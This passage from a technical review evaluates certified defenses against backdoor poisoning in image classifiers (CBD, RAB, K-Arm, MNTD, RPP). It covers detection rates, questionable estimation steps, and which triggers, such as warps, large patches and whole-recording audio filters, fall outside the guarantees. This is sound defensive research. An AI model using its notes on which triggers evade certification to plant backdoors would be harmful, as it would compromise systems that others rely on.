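| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 3% | 75% (25%) | 35% | 100% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chessboard | 6% | 100% (100%) | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 3% | 60% (40%) | 60% | 55% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean (false positives) | – | 25% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

CBD had a high false positive rate of 25% on CIFAR-10. The rate fell to zero when CBD discarded no shadow models, but it then detected only 50% of patch backdoors and 45% of blend backdoors on that dataset. Xiang, Xiong and Li set the thresholds for K-Arm and MNTD using knowledge of which models were backdoored, to keep false positives at 5%. When they gave CBD the same advantage, it detected 89.4% of backdoored models on average, compared with 82.8% for K-Arm and 35.6% for MNTD.

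MNTD did well only on CIFAR-10, where the suspect models had the same network design that its inventors, Xu and colleagues, had used. This may partly explain why its results on the other two datasets are so much worse than those they reported.

The chessboard has the smallest L2 norm of the three triggers and the highest guaranteed share on every dataset. The norm can't explain the difference between the other two, because blends have higher guaranteed shares than patches despite their larger estimated norms. Blends presumably withstand noise better than patches.

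Some of the guaranteed shares also depend on a doubtful step. Xiang, Xiong and Li estimate π as the observed share of the 1,024 noisy copies, without allowing for sampling error. If every copy of every triggered image gets the target label, their estimate of π is 1, and the condition holds however large the trigger is. With an allowance like the one in RAB, the estimate could be at most about 0.993. For house numbers, where σ was 0.39, the guarantee would cover norms only up to about 1.5, even with the lowest possible threshold. A noise blend with λ = 0.1 has an estimated norm of at least 1.6, so few if any of those blends should count as guaranteed, rather than 80%. Random triggers with a norm below 0.75 are much less affected.

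The noise is also much larger than a small local disturbance. The researchers choose σ by increasing it until the shadow models correctly label fewer than 10% of the noisy copies. At σ = 1.14, the typical noise in a pixel is larger than the whole range from black to white. With this much noise, clean models no longer spread their labels evenly, and in one test on house numbers their local dominant probability averaged about 0.44 instead of 0.1. Training on unbalanced classes did not raise this value in that test, so unbalanced data should not normally cause false alarms.

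CBD needs far fewer shadow models than MNTD, and using ten gave similar results in most cases. The main exception was patches on house numbers, where detection fell from 95% to 75%. Training one shadow model took less than a minute on the three smaller datasets but 41 minutes on TinyImageNet.

### Why a smaller norm helps both guarantees

Fainter triggers are easier to defend against with certainty, even though people find them harder to notice. The guarantees of RAB and CBD both depend only on how much two distributions of noisy data overlap. With RAB, a small trigger leaves the noisy poisoned data so similar to noisy clean data that the models' vote can't change much. With CBD, the finished model has already learned the trigger, so if the trigger is small, the inputs that get the target label lie close to ordinary images, where a defender can find them without knowing the trigger.

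RAB therefore suits triggers that are too weak for the models to learn through noise, and CBD suits triggers that the model has learned well. Xiang, Xiong and Li hope that such methods will eventually cover every attack together, but the gap is still very wide. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker poisoned 2,250 images. Adding a trigger with an L2 norm of 0.75 to each image produces a total change with a norm of about 36, while RAB with σ = 0.2 and 1,000 models covers at most about 0.5. An attack of that size could fall outside both guarantees if its trigger withstands noise only moderately well.

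Clipping cannot increase the norm of a change to a valid image, so it never weakens RAB's guarantee. A defender can therefore use the norm before clipping as a cautious estimate. Under CBD, clipping can lower the trigger's norm but may also make the trigger less resistant to noise.

### Why warps escape CBD but fail under noise

Warping triggers don't fit CBD's assumptions. A warp often has a large L2 norm, and the backdoor can depend on fine details that noise destroys. When it does, the classifier rarely assigns the target label to noisy copies of a warped image, so π is low, and the backdoor has little effect on the labels of noisy ordinary images.

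The same fragility makes the attack easy to disrupt. Xiang, Xiong and Li trained 20 models with the warping attack WaNet on traffic signs and another 20 on house numbers. They classified 1,024 noisy copies of each test input and took a majority vote. Attack success fell quickly even at small σ, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

That result is encouraging for warps but doesn't extend to every trigger outside CBD's guarantee. A large patch can fall outside the guarantee because of its L2 norm and still withstand noise very well. CBD may still detect such a patch, as it did most patches on traffic signs, but detection isn't guaranteed.

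### Guarantees for individual examples

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, use noise to find poisoned examples in a training set. They train a preliminary model on the suspect data, add noise to each example and measure how much the model's probabilities change. An unusually small change suggests a trigger. They prove that detection is guaranteed when the trigger's norm is above a threshold, the opposite of CBD's condition.

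The claim that a defense will catch every trigger with a large enough L2 norm looks doubtful. The usual smoothing argument shows that a trigger must have at least a certain norm if it withstands noise and its target label is rare among noisy copies of the original input. It does not show that every trigger with that norm withstands noise, so the defense might miss a large trigger that noise disrupts.

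The measured results are better than the theory guarantees. For patches with a norm of at least 0.8, the method found 90.4% to 99.9% of poisoned CIFAR-10 examples, depending on class imbalance. With smaller patches and a 10% poisoning rate, it found 99.7% when the classes were balanced but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. It also found 90.6% of examples with warps in a slightly unbalanced dataset, so the fragility of warps varies between models.

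False positives are the larger problem. For the patches with a norm of at least 0.8, the method flagged 5.9% to 29.6% of clean CIFAR-10 examples, although the paper's formula gives a limit of about 6% for its settings. The formula assumes that the clean examples used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as the ones being inspected, which was probably not true here.

Some newer guarantees don't depend on the trigger's norm. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) limits the chance of passing a poisoned image-text pair as clean by comparing the pair with a reference set of examples that the method has already identified as poisoned. The guarantee requires the new pair to be statistically interchangeable with that set, so a new kind of trigger could break it.

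### Speech

RAB, CBD and *RPP* were not tested on speech. Their formulas apply to any array of numbers, including a recording, but the noise needed would be a serious obstacle. In a one-second clip with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, a trigger 20 decibels below the speech has a norm of about 1.3. For RAB's guarantee to cover that trigger in just one training clip with a 90% vote, σ would have to be about 1, which is ten times the amplitude of the speech. A classifier would probably learn very little from such noisy recordings.

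A defender could add the noise to the spectrogram instead, but the guarantee's L2 limit would then apply to changes in the spectrogram rather than in the sound. Neither version would cover triggers that alter the whole recording, such as a filter that delays some frequencies, because the L2 norm of the change can exceed that of the speech.
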